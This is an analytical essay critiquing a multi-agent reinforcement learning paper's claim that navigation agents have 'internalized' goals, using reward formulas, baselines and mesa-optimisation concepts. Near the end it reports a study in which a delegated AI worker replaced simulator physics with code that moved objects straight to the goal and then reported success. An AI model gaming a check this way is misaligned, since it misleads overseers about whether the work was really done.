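# Does coordinated navigation show that learned agents have internalised goals and coordination logic?

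## The task, the claim and what "internalised" could mean

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) trains several agents in a shared environment by rewarding the outcomes of their actions. Researchers use it to obtain teams that divide up work without a dispatcher, usually hoping to apply them to delivery drones and warehouse robots. Teams trained this way often learn to spread out over a set of targets, which can suggest that the agents have taken in what the task is for and how to cooperate on it. In *Learning to Lead Themselves*, Kamthan (2025) trained three simulated agents to cover three landmarks and plotted their paths, the areas they visited and the actions they chose. He called the plots "concrete evidence that our agentic system has internalized task goals and coordination logic".

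The strength of that claim depends on what the agents could observe and compute, and on which of several meanings "internalized" has.

### Reward, policies and several learners at once

An agent here is a program that repeatedly receives an observation (a list of numbers) and picks an action. Its policy is the function that maps observations to actions. Usually the policy gives a probability for each available action, and the agent draws one at random using those probabilities. After each step the environment returns a reward, which is a single number, and training adjusts the policy to increase the accumulated reward. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) defines the cooperative problem as one in which every agent acts on its own local observations and the team receives one joint reward; a solution is a set of policies, one per agent.

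Kamthan used a common training method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). After each episode the training program works out a return for every time step t:

R_t = r_t + γ·r_(t+1) + γ²·r_(t+2) + …

The discount γ is 0.99, so later rewards count slightly less. A second network, the critic, estimates the return from the current situation. If the actual return is higher than the estimate, the program makes the chosen action more likely for that observation, and if it is lower, the program makes the action less likely. PPO discourages large changes by giving no further gain in the training objective for raising an action's probability above 1.2 times its old value or lowering it below 0.8 times. A small bonus for randomness keeps the agents exploring.

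That is nearly the whole mechanism. The reward appears in it only as a quantity in the training program, never as an input to the policy, so deleting the reward function after training would not change how the agents move.

When several agents learn at once, each agent's environment includes other agents whose behaviour keeps changing. *Fully Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that this makes it hard for separately trained agents to converge on the best joint behaviour. The common remedy is centralised training with decentralised execution, in which the learning algorithm may use information about all the agents, but each trained agent acts only on its own observations. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore distinguishes the algorithm from the agent, and this report should do the same. The agents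 do not necessarily contain the information that the algorithm used during training. Because the agents learn together, each one's policy is also fitted to the partners it trained with.

### Three agents, three landmarks

Kamthan's task is the standard cooperative navigation task, called simple_spread in the software. It comes from a set of small particle worlds that OpenAI released in 2017. Kamthan used the version distributed in the PettingZoo library, and the task is now in a successor package, MPE2.

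According to its source code, PettingZoo's *Simple Spread* starts each episode by placing three agents and three landmarks at random in a square running from −1 to 1 in both directions. The landmarks stay fixed for the episode's 25 steps. At each step, every agent chooses one of five actions: stay, left, right, down or up. The program does not assign landmarks to agents.

The program gives a reward at every step. With the default settings, agent i receives

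r_i = −½ × (sum, over the three landmarks, of the distance to the nearest agent) − ½ × (number of teammates that agent i is touching)

Two agents collide when their centres are less than 0.3 apart. The team shares the distance part of the reward, but each agent has its own collision part, so the reward is not fully shared by default, although people often describe it that way.

Three agents can pair off with three landmarks in six ways, and each brings the distance sum to zero, so the formula ranks them equally. It also doesn't assign each agent a landmark. An agent in the middle of the map may be the nearest one to all three landmarks, and an agent that is nearest to none adds nothing to the distance sum at that moment, wherever it is heading.

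Kamthan prints a different formula, with squared distances and no collision term. If the team covers two landmarks exactly and leaves the third one unit away, the distance sum is 1 under either formula. If each landmark is a third of a unit from its nearest agent, the plain sum is still 1, but the squared sum is a third. Squaring therefore favours small misses on every landmark over one large miss. The code that Kamthan shows calls the PettingZoo environment without changing its settings, so his agents most likely trained on the software's formula. He also describes the feedback as sparse, although the agents receive a reward at every step. It is odd for a paper to claim that agents have internalised the task's goals while misdescribing the objective those goals are supposed to match.

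There is a similar mismatch in the observation, which is a list of 18 numbers.

| Entries | In the PettingZoo software | In Kamthan's description |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | own velocity, own position | own position, own velocity |
| 5–10 | direction and distance to each of the three landmarks | the same |
| 11–18 | relative positions of the two teammates (4 numbers), then messages from them (4 numbers, always zero because these agents are silent) | relative positions and velocities of the two teammates |

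Both lists add up to 18, so the input size that Kamthan reports fits either one. The source code for the standard software leaves out teammates' velocities, so an agent observes where its teammates are but not which way they are moving. The general MPE2 documentation is consistent with this, since it lists two other tasks in the collection as the ones where agents observe each other's speed.

The program also lists the landmarks in the same order for every agent at every step. Each landmark's position in the list therefore serves as a label that all the agents share and did not have to learn.

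Kamthan calls the landmarks "static" and "fixed". In the software, they don't move during an episode. His wording could also mean that he kept them in the same places across episodes, in which case memorising three locations would have been enough to succeed.

### The network

Each agent's policy in Kamthan's study is a small neural network. Its 18 inputs feed a single hidden layer of 128 units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Five more weighted sums turn the 128 outputs into scores for the five actions, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Each agent's network has 3,077 adjustable numbers in total.

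The network has no memory. The same 18 numbers always produce the same five probabilities, so an agent cannot store a decision such as "I am taking the left landmark". If it sticks with one landmark for a whole episode, it must make that choice again at every step from the current positions. Its only information about the past is its own velocity, which shows where it was just heading.

The three agents do not share weights. In many cooperative set-ups, all agents run the same network, and designers tell them apart by adding an index number to the observation, as *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes. Kamthan's agents need no index because training can encode a different role in each agent's weights.

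Each agent has its own critic, a separate network that takes in the observations of all three agents. The critic computes estimates for training and is not used at run time. Kamthan calls his method IPPO, for independent PPO, but in IPPO the critic too usually works from local inputs alone, and a version with a centralised critic is usually called MAPPO. The label matters only because "independent" might suggest that the agents learned without pooled information, when the critics did pool the agents' observations during training.

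### Three senses of an internalised goal

Someone who says that these agents have internalised a goal could mean any of the following.

(a) *A trained disposition* means that training has given the agents policies that tend to bring about a certain outcome, here agents on landmarks. The agents need not represent that outcome internally.

(b) *A represented target.* Some part of the agent's internal activity represents the target it is heading for, and that representation steers its actions. In this task the observation includes the locations of all three landmarks, so finding them in the hidden layer would be unsurprising. Evidence for a represented target must show that the internal activity encodes which landmark the agent is going to, and that its actions depend on this encoding.

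(c) *An objective used to evaluate options.* The agent compares possible moves or plans by some standard of its own and chooses the best one.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) address the gap between (a) and (c) in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They distinguish what a system is optimised to do from what it optimises for, if anything. Their example is a bottle cap. A designer chose its shape because it keeps water in the bottle, but the cap doesn't search for ways to do that. On their definition, a system is an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. This depends on the system's internal structure, so good results don't establish that it is an optimiser.

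They use this definition to distinguish two objectives. The training objective ("base objective") is the criterion training uses to select among possible networks; for Kamthan's agents it is the expected reward. A learned objective ("mesa-objective") is the criterion the trained network itself uses to choose, and it exists only if the network is an optimiser in the sense just given. The two can differ. Suppose an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical reward throughout training, and only a maze with blue doors and red furniture will show which one the agent learned. Cooperative navigation also has nearly equivalent goals. An agent can earn high reward by pursuing "bring down the team's distance sum", "get to a landmark with nobody near it" or, provided its partners take slots one and three, "get to the landmark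 in slot two".

Hubinger and colleagues also use "internalization" in a demanding technical sense, to mean that the learned objective has shifted until it agrees robustly with the training objective, in new conditions as well as old. A network with no learned objective has internalised nothing in this sense, however well it performs. Kamthan gives no sign of using the word this way.

I think sense (c) is improbable in a network this small, though not impossible. Most of the considerations that Hubinger and colleagues list count against it. In their toy model, training has a total amount P of optimisation available, and there are N situations that each need a distinct policy. The learned system may do an amount x of optimising for itself, which takes f(x) of training's total to produce. Each situation then benefits from (P − f(x))/N + x. As N grows, the first term shrinks and learned search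 becomes more advantageous. Cooperative navigation has endlessly many starting positions, but one short rule might serve nearly all of them, so N in the relevant sense may be small. They also mention tic-tac-toe as a task that simple rules solve outright, and they expect low capacity and lack of memory to make learned search less likely. These arguments are theoretical, and Hubinger and colleagues admit that nobody has a general and precise definition of an optimiser. Without one, even Kamthan's network is hard to classify. It computes a score for each of five actions, which one could call evaluating options, but the scores might come from anticipating where each move leads or might be trained reflexes in numerical form, and we can't tell which from the architecture alone.

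Sense (b) is more plausible, and there is recent work on how to look for it. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied a language model that moves through a grid towards a goal square. They examined its behaviour and, separately, trained small models to read information from its internal activity. These small models recovered a coarse map of the agent's position and the goal's, and the agent's moves were broadly consistent with that map. The moves could be consistent with the map without being steered by it, so this is stronger evidence for the first half of (b) than for the second. The behavioural results show why success rates alone don't establish what an agent's goal is. In grids containing a key that opened nothing, the agent reached the goal 98.9% of the time but picked up the key in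 17% of runs.

Psychologists have long had a test for a related distinction, between acting on a goal and acting out of habit. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes goals as representations that control behaviour and combine with knowledge of the world, including new knowledge. In the test, a rat learns the way to water in a maze, and the experimenter then moves the water. If the rat soon stops going to the old place, with little further training, that is evidence that it has a goal, whereas a rat that keeps going there seems to be acting out of habit.

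This test would be far too easy in the landmark task if it only involved moving the landmarks. They already move at every reset, and their new locations are in the observation, so a pure reflex such as "move along the vector in slot two" follows them perfectly. A closer analogue would be to make one landmark worthless. But Kamthan's agents have no input that would indicate the change. With frozen weights, they would keep covering that landmark whether or not they had internalised goals, so failing the test would reflect their inputs more than their goals.

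It can also be unclear what an agent's goal is. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, give the example of a mouse that runs to a piece of cheese. It might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. They argue that behaviour rarely settles such questions and that looking inside the system brings conceptual problems of its own, so a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well some formal model fits the system. Similarly, the goal of an agent on a landmark could be to reach that landmark, to reach any free landmark, or to have all three covered. Only the last should be called the "task goal", and the team could have it in sense (a) even if no single agent represents anything beyond its own destination. I don't think this argument makes the inquiry pointless. Someone who states a candidate goal precisely can still test whether behaviour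 follows that goal or a named rival, although this is more modest than learning what the agent "really" wants.

### Three senses of coordination logic

"Coordination logic" splits up in much the same way.

(a) The agents' *actions fit together* when they end up on different landmarks. They can do this without taking any notice of one another if training has taught the first network to go to slot one, the second to slot two and the third to slot three.

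(b) *Actions that respond to teammates.* The agent's action probabilities change when one teammate is moved and the other inputs stay the same. This is true of an agent that gives up a landmark when a teammate is closer to it, but also of one that merely swerves to avoid a collision, so (b) is a weak property unless one says what the response is.

(c) *A model of what teammates will do* would mean that the agent predicts where the others are going and uses the prediction to choose its actions. In this task it would have to predict from positions alone, because it has no memory and doesn't observe its teammates' velocities. That might still be possible, since the partners never changed during training and each always occupies the same slots in the observation, so the weights could have encoded each partner's habits.

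According to the documentation of MPE2's *Simple Spread*, agents can still learn "locally-greedy covering policies without needing global information" when a designer limits each agent's view to its nearest neighbours. This is a comment in a software manual, which gives no experiment to support it, but it suggests that good coverage may need little coordination beyond (a) and some simple form of (b).

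Agents with any of these properties can behave the same way on the training distribution, but they behave differently when the conditions change. For each property, the table predicts how an agent would behave if it had that property and nothing stronger.

| Property | Change | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Goal (a), disposition | layouts unlike those in training | none: coverage may hold up or collapse |
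| Goal (b), represented target | someone overwrites the internal signal for the target and leaves the observation alone | the agent heads for the other landmark |
| Goal (c), objective | the practised move now scores badly on the objective and an unpractised one scores well | the agent makes the unpractised move |
| Coordination (a), fit | a teammate stops playing its usual part | the agent goes where it would have gone anyway |
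| Coordination (b), response | someone shifts a teammate and nothing else | the agent's action probabilities change |
| Coordination (c), prediction | two teammates with different habits swap places | the agent adjusts to where each one usually goes |

The last row is the least secure, because a reflex tuned to the teammate slots could produce the same adjustment without any prediction. Distinguishing a reflex from prediction probably requires looking inside the network.

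Kamthan gives up the strongest readings of his claim a few pages after making it. He writes that his agents are "reactive within an episode and memoryless across episodes", that they do not plan far ahead or reason about others' beliefs, and that they have "no explicit goals beyond coverage". An earlier table in the paper contrasts agentic systems, which decide from long-term goals and internal state, with reactive ones, which decide from immediate input. A network without memory is reactive by that definition. This largely rules out coordination in sense (c), and it rules out any ambitious version of goals in sense (c). The weakest readings are hardly in dispute, since he reports success in about 91% of episodes, and if "internalized" means only a disposition, it adds nothing to "trained". The open questions concern sense (b) for both goals and coordination, namely whether a represented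 target steers each agent and whether each agent's choice of landmark responds to where its teammates are.

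## What movement plots and success rates show

Kamthan supports his claim with seven kinds of evidence: a training curve, a plot of the agents' paths, a map of the areas they visited, a histogram of their actions, the average distance between them, a success rate, and a measure of how random their policies are. All seven describe what the agents did. He doesn't report the same measurements for agents that move at random, follow a script or are untrained, so readers have to make those comparisons themselves, though some take only a little arithmetic.

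### The success rate

The success rate is the strongest of the seven. Kamthan counts an episode as successful if every landmark has a different agent within 0.10 of it. He reports success in 91% of episodes, with a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points across five seeds (training runs that start from different random numbers).

Luck can't explain this. Suppose three agents land at random points in the 2-by-2 square. A circle of radius 0.10 has an area of about 0.0314, so a given agent lands within 0.10 of a given landmark with probability 0.0314/4, or about 0.00785 (slightly less if the landmark is near an edge). If each agent is assigned a different landmark, the probability that all three land close enough is 0.00785³, or about 4.8 in ten million. There are six ways to assign the landmarks, so the total is about three in a million. Kamthan doesn't specify whether the agents must be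 in place at the end of the episode or just at some point during it. But even if they jumped to new random points at each of the 25 steps, they would succeed in at most about 7 episodes in 100,000.

So the agents have a real skill, and they seem to acquire it reliably. If each seed contributed 100 episodes, chance alone would make the success rates differ by about 2.9 points. That is not far below the 3.5 that Kamthan reports, so the five runs may have been equally good.

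However, the rate doesn't show how the agents divide up the landmarks, because all six pairings count equally. A table of which agent ended up on which landmark would have helped. If agent one took the same landmark in nearly every episode of a run, that would suggest a fixed division of roles. If its landmark varied with the starting positions, the division would seem more flexible. Kamthan writes that the agents "learned to navigate toward consistent zones" and describes this as a preference for certain roles, which sounds like a fixed division, but he gives no counts. Policies that ignore teammates altogether might also score well, so the right baseline for the 91% is their success rate, not that of random placement.

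In the logs of the 9% of episodes that failed, Kamthan found pairs of agents competing for the same landmark and agents that wavered without settling on any, often because of where they had started. If every agent always went to its own landmark, no two would compete for one. Competition is therefore weak evidence that at least one agent's choice varies with the situation, though a noisy, half-trained policy could produce the same behaviour. Five seeds with 100 episodes each would give about 45 failures, enough to tabulate the starting positions that lead to failure.

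### When the agents learned

Kamthan gives several accounts of when coordination appeared, and they don't agree.

| Evidence | Timing in Kamthan's account |
|---|---|
| Training curve, 1,500 episodes | almost random for 200 episodes, rapid improvement until 500, then a plateau |
| Discussion of the results | erratic for the first 100 episodes, with the success rate still rising at 300 |
| Distance between agents, 100-episode runs | stable within 30–40 episodes |
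| Success rate, 100-episode runs | up from 45% to 85% within 25 episodes, then a plateau |

At the default episode length, 25 episodes give each agent 625 steps of experience. In one analysis, agents cover all the landmarks 85% of the time after that much training, which is hard to reconcile with another analysis in which they still act almost at random after eight times as much.

The 45% is also strange, because Kamthan reports that the policies began close to maximum randomness, and agents acting that randomly should almost never cover all three landmarks. The agents might have improved fast enough during the first 20 or so episodes to raise the average, but readers can't check this because he marks the analysis of success over time as "not shown".

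The caption of his chart also suggests that the 91% is an average over all 100 training episodes, which would be a problem. If success rose steadily from 45% to 85% over the first 25 episodes, averaging 65%, the other 75 would need a success rate of almost 100% to bring the overall average up to 91%. That rules out a plateau with regular failures. More likely, the 91% comes from the end of training or from a separate evaluation.

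Besides the learning speed, these discrepancies affect whether the plots and metrics can be read together. Kamthan lists training lengths of 100, 500 and 1,500 episodes, and the plotted paths may come from agents trained for much longer than those behind the success rate. In his conclusion, he treats the plots and metrics as complementary evidence about one system. If they describe different agents, the plots can't fill gaps in the metrics, or the reverse.

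He attributes the slow start to sparse rewards, which agents rarely receive, and later treats the emergence of coordination "under sparse reward conditions" as a sign that agentic behaviour can arise by itself. But this task's reward isn't sparse. The training program scores every step by distance to the landmarks, so it is less surprising that agents learn to approach them.

### The distance between agents

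Kamthan finds that the average distance between pairs of agents settles at 0.651 ± 0.005. He concludes that this "reflects intentional spatial spreading" and that the small standard deviation confirms robust coordination.

The missing comparison is the distance between agents that aren't trying to spread out. For two random points in a square with sides of length 1, the average distance has an exact formula:

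(2 + √2 + 5 ln(1 + √2)) / 15 ≈ 0.521

Agents placed uniformly at random in a square with sides of length 2 would be about 1.04 apart on average. The trained agents average 0.651, which is much closer together, so this distance can't be evidence that they deliberately spread out. It doesn't mean that they coordinate badly either, since the task rewards them for being on landmarks and not for being far apart.

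The number may instead reflect where the landmarks were. If the landmarks stay in the same places in every episode, successful agents finish at the corners of the same triangle, and the average distance between them is the average length of its sides. That average is the same whichever agent takes which corner, and whether or not the agents notice each other. Five runs with the same triangle would also give nearly the same number, which would explain the small standard deviation.

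If the program draws new landmarks for each episode, as the standard software does, an average distance of 0.651 between agents is hard to explain. Agents would start about 1.04 apart on average and finish about 1.04 apart too, because the landmarks are also placed at random. The average would dip on the way, since points halfway between a random start and a random destination are less spread out, but only to about 0.73. (The dip is smaller if agents choose landmarks near where they start.) The average for the whole episode should therefore be well above 0.651. The agreement between seeds would also be surprising. The average distance among three random points varies by about 0.3 from one layout to the next, so averages over 100 new layouts should differ between seeds by about 0.03, six times the reported figure.

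Other remarks suggest that the landmarks were fixed across episodes. Kamthan lists tests with "dynamic landmark positions" as future work and refers to agents going to consistent zones. If the landmarks were fixed, good coverage would be little evidence that the agents use their view of them at all.

### Paths, visited areas and actions

Kamthan makes the claim about internalised goals at the end of his discussion of three plots, so these carry much of the weight.

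In the first plot, he overlays the paths of all three agents from 25 evaluation episodes, with one colour per agent and three crosses for the landmarks. He sees agents converging on "respective landmarks with minimal overlap" and takes this as a strong sign of "firm coordination protocols". Three crosses could mark the landmarks for all 25 episodes only if the landmarks never moved. If they moved every episode, there would be 75 positions to mark.

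Agents with separate destinations naturally take separate paths. Three people walking from different places to different shops will mostly stay apart, even if they aren't watching each other. An overlay also doesn't show timing, so two paths that cross may belong to agents that passed the same point ten steps apart, or in different episodes. The picture therefore can't support his statement that the agents reduce collisions. A count of collisions could, especially if compared with the count for agents that can't see each other.

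A more useful plot would show pairs of episodes that differ only in one teammate's starting position. If the other agents change destination, they respond to that teammate in some way. If they take the same paths, the separation in the original plot came from something other than a response to that teammate's position. Overlaying 25 unrelated episodes makes this comparison impossible because the landmarks and starting positions all vary at once.

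The heatmap shows how often the three agents combined visited each part of the square during 100 episodes. Kamthan reads it as evidence of "partial task specialization", but it would look the same whether each agent kept to its own region or all three wandered everywhere. A separate map for each agent would have been a better test. He also concludes that the agents "efficiently sweep the space", although the task doesn't reward sweeping, and an agent that has reached a landmark does best by staying there.

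His description of the heatmap also conflicts with the evidence for fixed landmarks. He writes that visits are not concentrated around the landmarks and that agents often pass through the centre. If agents reached the same three places in 91% of episodes and then stayed, those places should stand out on the heatmap. Landmarks that move between episodes should produce a diffuse map, since an agent crossing from a random start to a random destination often passes near the middle. Perhaps the heatmap comes from a different set-up, or from agents that reached their landmarks late. We can't combine it with the path plot unless we know which landmarks each one used.

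The action histogram counts how often the agents chose each of the five actions. Up, down and right are the most common, and "stay" makes up a noticeable share. Kamthan interprets the movements as "strategic locomotion toward landmarks" and the stays as "controlled idling". But an agent choosing at random would also mix frequent movement with some staying, moving 80% of the time and staying 20%. The rarity of "left" is more interesting because, with landmarks and starting points drawn evenly across the square, agents should need to go left about as often as right. The shortage would make sense if the landmarks were fixed and lay mostly to the right of where agents started, but it might also be a quirk of how these particular networks steer.

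The histogram can't support his further claim that the policies remain stochastic, meaning that they still choose partly at random. A completely deterministic agent that goes up to some landmarks and right to others also produces a varied histogram. Testing for randomness requires checking whether an agent varies its action when the observation stays the same, but the histogram pools actions over all observations.

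### The training curve and policy entropy

The training curve shows average reward per episode, smoothed over 100 episodes. Kamthan infers from the steep rise that agents began to discover coordinated strategies, "likely learning to avoid crowding". But the rise could come from better navigation, fewer collisions or both. Separate curves for the two parts of the reward would have shown which.

The height of the reward curve is a bigger problem. Kamthan writes that the reward never exceeds about −110 and attributes this to leftover exploration and occasional competition for landmarks. Some shortfall from zero is unavoidable, because agents lose reward at every step on the way to their landmarks. But −110 seems far too low for agents that succeed 91% of the time.

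He defines episode reward as each agent's total, averaged over agents. With 25 steps, −110 means −4.4 per step. Under the software's reward formula, the distance part can't go below −4.24 while everyone stays inside the square, and it gets that low only if all three agents sit in one corner with all three landmarks in the opposite one. Perhaps the curve sums the agents' rewards instead of averaging them, in which case each agent receives about −1.47 per step. A single motionless agent at a random spot, with no teammates, would receive −½ × 3 × 1.04, or about −1.56. Three motionless agents would do better than −1.47, since only the agent nearest each landmark counts, so on this reading the trained agents at their best do worse than agents that never move.

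That can't be true of a team that covers every landmark in nine episodes out of ten. The most likely explanations are that the episodes used for the curve were several times longer than the default, that the code scaled the reward differently, or that the curve comes from other agents. Plotting an untrained team's reward on the same axes would have exposed the problem and made the curve interpretable.

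Policy entropy measures how unpredictable an agent's next action is. For action probabilities p, it is

H = −Σ p ln p

The entropy of an agent's action choice is ln 5, or about 1.61, when five actions are equally likely, and zero when one action is certain. In Kamthan's runs, entropy starts at 1.58 and falls to 0.406. He also reports that the most likely action ends up with a probability of about 91–92%. The two results are consistent, since the entropy is 0.409 if one action has a probability of 91.5% and the other four share the rest equally. At that probability, each agent would choose a different action about twice in a 25-step episode.

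Kamthan associates the fall in entropy with "stable role formation" and goal-directed action, but it shows only that the agents became decisive. An agent that always presses "left" has an entropy of zero but no useful role. He also interprets the remaining entropy as a sign that agents "preserve multiple workable choices", which he calls a plurality of plans. But entropy measures uncertainty about the next step, not the destination. An agent whose landmark lies diagonally up and to the right might choose "up" and "right" with equal probability. Its entropy would be 0.69, well above the reported average, although it has only one destination. The training bonus for randomness would also preserve some entropy even if the agents had nothing left to decide.

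Learning about roles from entropy would require looking at particular situations. Entropy might be high when an agent is halfway between two free landmarks, and might fall when a teammate moves towards one of them. Averaging over all situations mixes these moments with many steps where the right move is obvious.

### Kamthan's comparisons and qualifications

Kamthan includes a table comparing his method with two others, QMIX and MADDPG, but takes their results from the literature. The QMIX figures are win rates in the video game StarCraft. The MADDPG figures include cooperative navigation with three agents, but as an average distance of 1.767 and a collision count, not a success rate. He acknowledges that proper benchmarking remains to be done. Even a fair comparison of training methods would not show what any of the agents had learned, since two methods can produce the same simple policy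 at different speeds.

He is also more careful elsewhere than in the sentence about internalised goals. He presents the study as a lightweight baseline on a stylised task, calls the agents reactive and memoryless, and writes that intention "emerges as a behavioral bias, not as deliberative planning or social commitment". A behavioural bias is close to the weakest sense of an internalised goal, a trained disposition, and the success rate supports the claim that the agents have one.

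He goes a little further in his conclusion, claiming that the behaviour is "more than raw reflex" and involves "on-the-fly negotiation". But most people would call the output of a memoryless network a reflex, however complicated it is. Negotiation would at least require agents to adjust to one another, and none of the seven pieces of evidence isolates that. The best support for negotiation is the handful of failures in which agents competed for a landmark and their adjustments didn't work.

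### Two other studies of learned coordination

*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (Grupen, 2023), an earlier study, shows what baselines can add. Grupen trained pursuers to catch an evader that moves at least as fast as they do. The evader follows a fixed rule that steers it away from the pursuers, and the space wraps around at the edges so it can't simply run off. Pursuers receive a reward of 50 for a capture and lose 0.1 on every other step, so this reward really is sparse. To get learning started, Grupen first gave the pursuers a speed advantage and experience of successful solo behaviour, then gradually slowed them down.

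He argues that the trained pursuers exchange implicit signals. Implicit communication normally means conveying information without intending to, which raises the question of what an artificial agent intends. He therefore defines an implicit signal as one that an agent's physical position generates. Teammates can observe this signal passively, and the agent need not intend it.

Slow pursuers make for a more demanding task than landmark coverage. A faster pursuer can catch the evader by chasing it in a straight line, while slower ones have to cut off its escape. Grupen compared his pursuers with several scripted and learned strategies. His still succeeded at half the evader's speed, whereas all the others failed once the pursuers' speed fell below 80% of it. He also examined where pursuers stood around the evader at the moment of capture, and he estimated how much one pursuer's behaviour influences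 another's. This came to as much as 0.375 bits per step for his pursuers and at most 0.15 for the competing strategies. (One bit is the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question.)

This is better evidence than a plot of paths, because the baselines show that simpler strategies fail and the influence measure directly concerns how the agents relate to each other. It still doesn't establish Grupen's conclusion that the pursuers rely heavily on implicit signals. They all watch the same evader, so their movements could be related because they react to it and not to each other. Grupen also equates beating a strategy with having more sophisticated coordination or signalling, but a team might win for other reasons, such as better individual steering.

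A recent study of language models uses "internalize" in a narrower sense and gives more direct evidence for it. In *Recursive Self-Improvement Through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave a model research-programming tasks and had it act as a coordinator that could delegate parts to copies of itself. During data collection, the prompt included detailed instructions for dividing up the work. The researchers then removed those instructions from the records of the best runs and trained the model to reproduce what it had done. Afterwards they gave it tasks without any instructions to delegate, and repeated the whole procedure once.

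| Model and prompt | Runs with delegation | Runs in which one worker used another's code |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, task only | 1 of 110 | 1 of 110 |
| After one round of training, task only | 48 of 110 | 42 of 110 |
| After two rounds, task only | 87 of 110 | 83 of 110 |
| Original model, told to delegate | 110 of 110 | 103 of 110 |

Lee and colleagues define the behaviour as events that anyone can count in the logs. They count delegation when a worker's reply comes back without a tool error, and a code handoff when a worker reads a Python file that another worker wrote before finishing. They also measure the behaviour before training under the same prompt, which Kamthan doesn't do for his plots. "Internalised" here means the model now does without prompting what it previously did only when instructed.

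They also checked whether the training data contained the behaviour. For the first round, they audited 114 of the 119 selected runs. All 114 contained delegation and 98 contained code handoffs, but training used the delegation from only 112 runs and complete handoffs from only 79. The model therefore learned to do what its training examples demonstrated, and some of those examples used tasks that also appear in the test.

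This supports only the claim that the model has a trained disposition to delegate. The last row of the table shows that the original model could already delegate when asked, so training changed only how readily it delegates. Lee and colleagues say this too, and add that their audit can't trace an action to a particular training example or separate the effect of the instructions from the selection of good runs. The counts don't show whether the model delegates because it expects better results or because similar prompts were followed by delegation in its training data.

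One of their own examples shows that models can coordinate well without achieving the goal of a task. In a robotics run, the trained model's evaluation showed that its simulated robot failed at pushing an object and operating a lever, so the model asked a worker to revise the simulator. The worker replaced the physical forces with code that moved things directly towards the goal, then reported success on all three types of task. The delegation worked smoothly, and the result was preferred to the original model's in five of the six external judgments.

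## Simple policies that produce the same results

Kamthan's agents could plausibly have learned any of five policies simple enough to write by hand. Under the right conditions, two of these policies could reach the same 91% success rate without any agent responding to another.

### Five candidate policies

Under a *fixed-place policy*, each agent goes to a memorised spot. Agent one might head for the point (0.4, 0.7) whatever it observes about the landmarks. If the landmarks never move and the three spots match their positions, the team covers every landmark from any starting position. Each agent needs only its own position and velocity.

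Under a *fixed-index policy*, each agent goes to the landmark at a set position in its observation. Agent one goes to the first landmark listed, agent two to the second, and agent three to the third. Because PettingZoo lists the landmarks in the same order for every agent, the three always choose different landmarks, even if the landmarks' locations change every episode. The policy requires the agents to differ from one another, which Kamthan's separate networks allow.

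A network like his could implement the fixed-index policy with very little of its capacity. Suppose the landmark in the agent's slot is dx to the agent's right and dy above it. One hidden unit outputs dx when it is positive, another outputs −dx when that is positive, and two more do the same for dy. If these four units feed the scores for right, left, up and down with a large weight, and "stay" has a small constant score, the agent moves along the axis with the greater remaining distance and stops when it arrives. Including the agent's own velocity in the sums lets it brake. This policy uses four of the 128 hidden units and four of the 18 inputs, and none of those inputs concerns teammates.

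The fixed-index policy would succeed on almost all random layouts, provided the agents arrive in time. Two agents touch when their centres are less than 0.3 apart, so if two landmarks are less than 0.1 apart, the agents can't both be within 0.10 of their landmarks without touching. Two random points in the square are that close about 0.75% of the time, and there are three pairs of landmarks. Even if agents could never overlap, this would prevent success on at most about 2.3% of layouts.

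However, the fixed-index policy earns less reward than it could. When agents and landmarks are both placed at random, each of the six pairings is equally likely to have the shortest total distance, so the fixed pairing is the shortest in only one episode in six, and in the rest the agents travel further than they need to. The reward therefore gives agents some incentive to move away from this policy during training, but the success rate wouldn't show whether they had. Kamthan could check by counting how often the team used the shortest pairing in his existing logs. About 17% would suggest fixed roles, and a much higher figure would suggest that the agents' positions affect which landmark each one goes to.

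Under a *nearest-landmark policy*, each agent goes to the closest landmark and ignores its teammates. The policy needs no convention (an arbitrary division of roles that works among agents trained together), and the three agents could have identical networks. Its weakness is that two agents often have the same closest landmark.

A *yielding policy* addresses this. Each agent goes to the closest landmark but gives it up when a teammate is closer. An agent can work this out from its observation, because subtracting a teammate's relative position from a landmark's gives the vector from that teammate to the landmark. However, an agent in the middle of the map can be the closest to all three landmarks, and its teammates would then give up all of them. One version that works is to match the closest agent and landmark, set both aside, and repeat with those that remain. All three agents observe the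 same six positions, so each can compute the matching independently and get the same result.

Under a *partner-predicting policy*, each agent predicts where its teammates will go and takes what is left. It might predict from their positions or from what training has built into its weights about their habits. At least one agent also needs a tendency that doesn't depend on its predictions, because if two agents each expect the other to take the left landmark, neither goes there. This policy is close to yielding, since an agent that gives up a landmark to a closer teammate is in effect assuming that the teammate will take it. The two policies differ when a teammate has an unusual habit, such as always choosing the landmark furthest away. A partner-predicting agent that has trained with that teammate can adjust, while a yielding agent will keep misjudging it.

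### Why the nearest-landmark policy can't exceed 22%

Each landmark has a catchment area, the part of the square that is closer to it than to the other two. Let v1, v2 and v3 be the three areas as shares of the whole square, so that they add up to 1. An agent that starts at a random point starts in the first area with probability v1, and similarly for the others. Under the nearest-landmark policy, the team succeeds only if one agent starts in each area. There are six ways to assign three agents to three areas, and each has probability v1·v2·v3, so

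P(success) = 6 · v1 · v2 · v3

The product of three numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal, so the probability of success is at most 6 × (1/3)³, or about 22%. It is 18% if the areas cover 50%, 30% and 20% of the square, and 8.4% if they cover 70%, 20% and 10%. Few random layouts divide the square evenly, so the average over many layouts must be below 22%.

The formula assumes that agents stay in the catchment area where they start, which is true if they head straight for their closest landmark. Kamthan's agents choose among horizontal and vertical moves, so one might occasionally cross a boundary and switch landmarks. Collisions could have the same effect. But these switches would have to turn 69 of every 100 episodes from failures into successes to raise the success rate from 22% to 91%.

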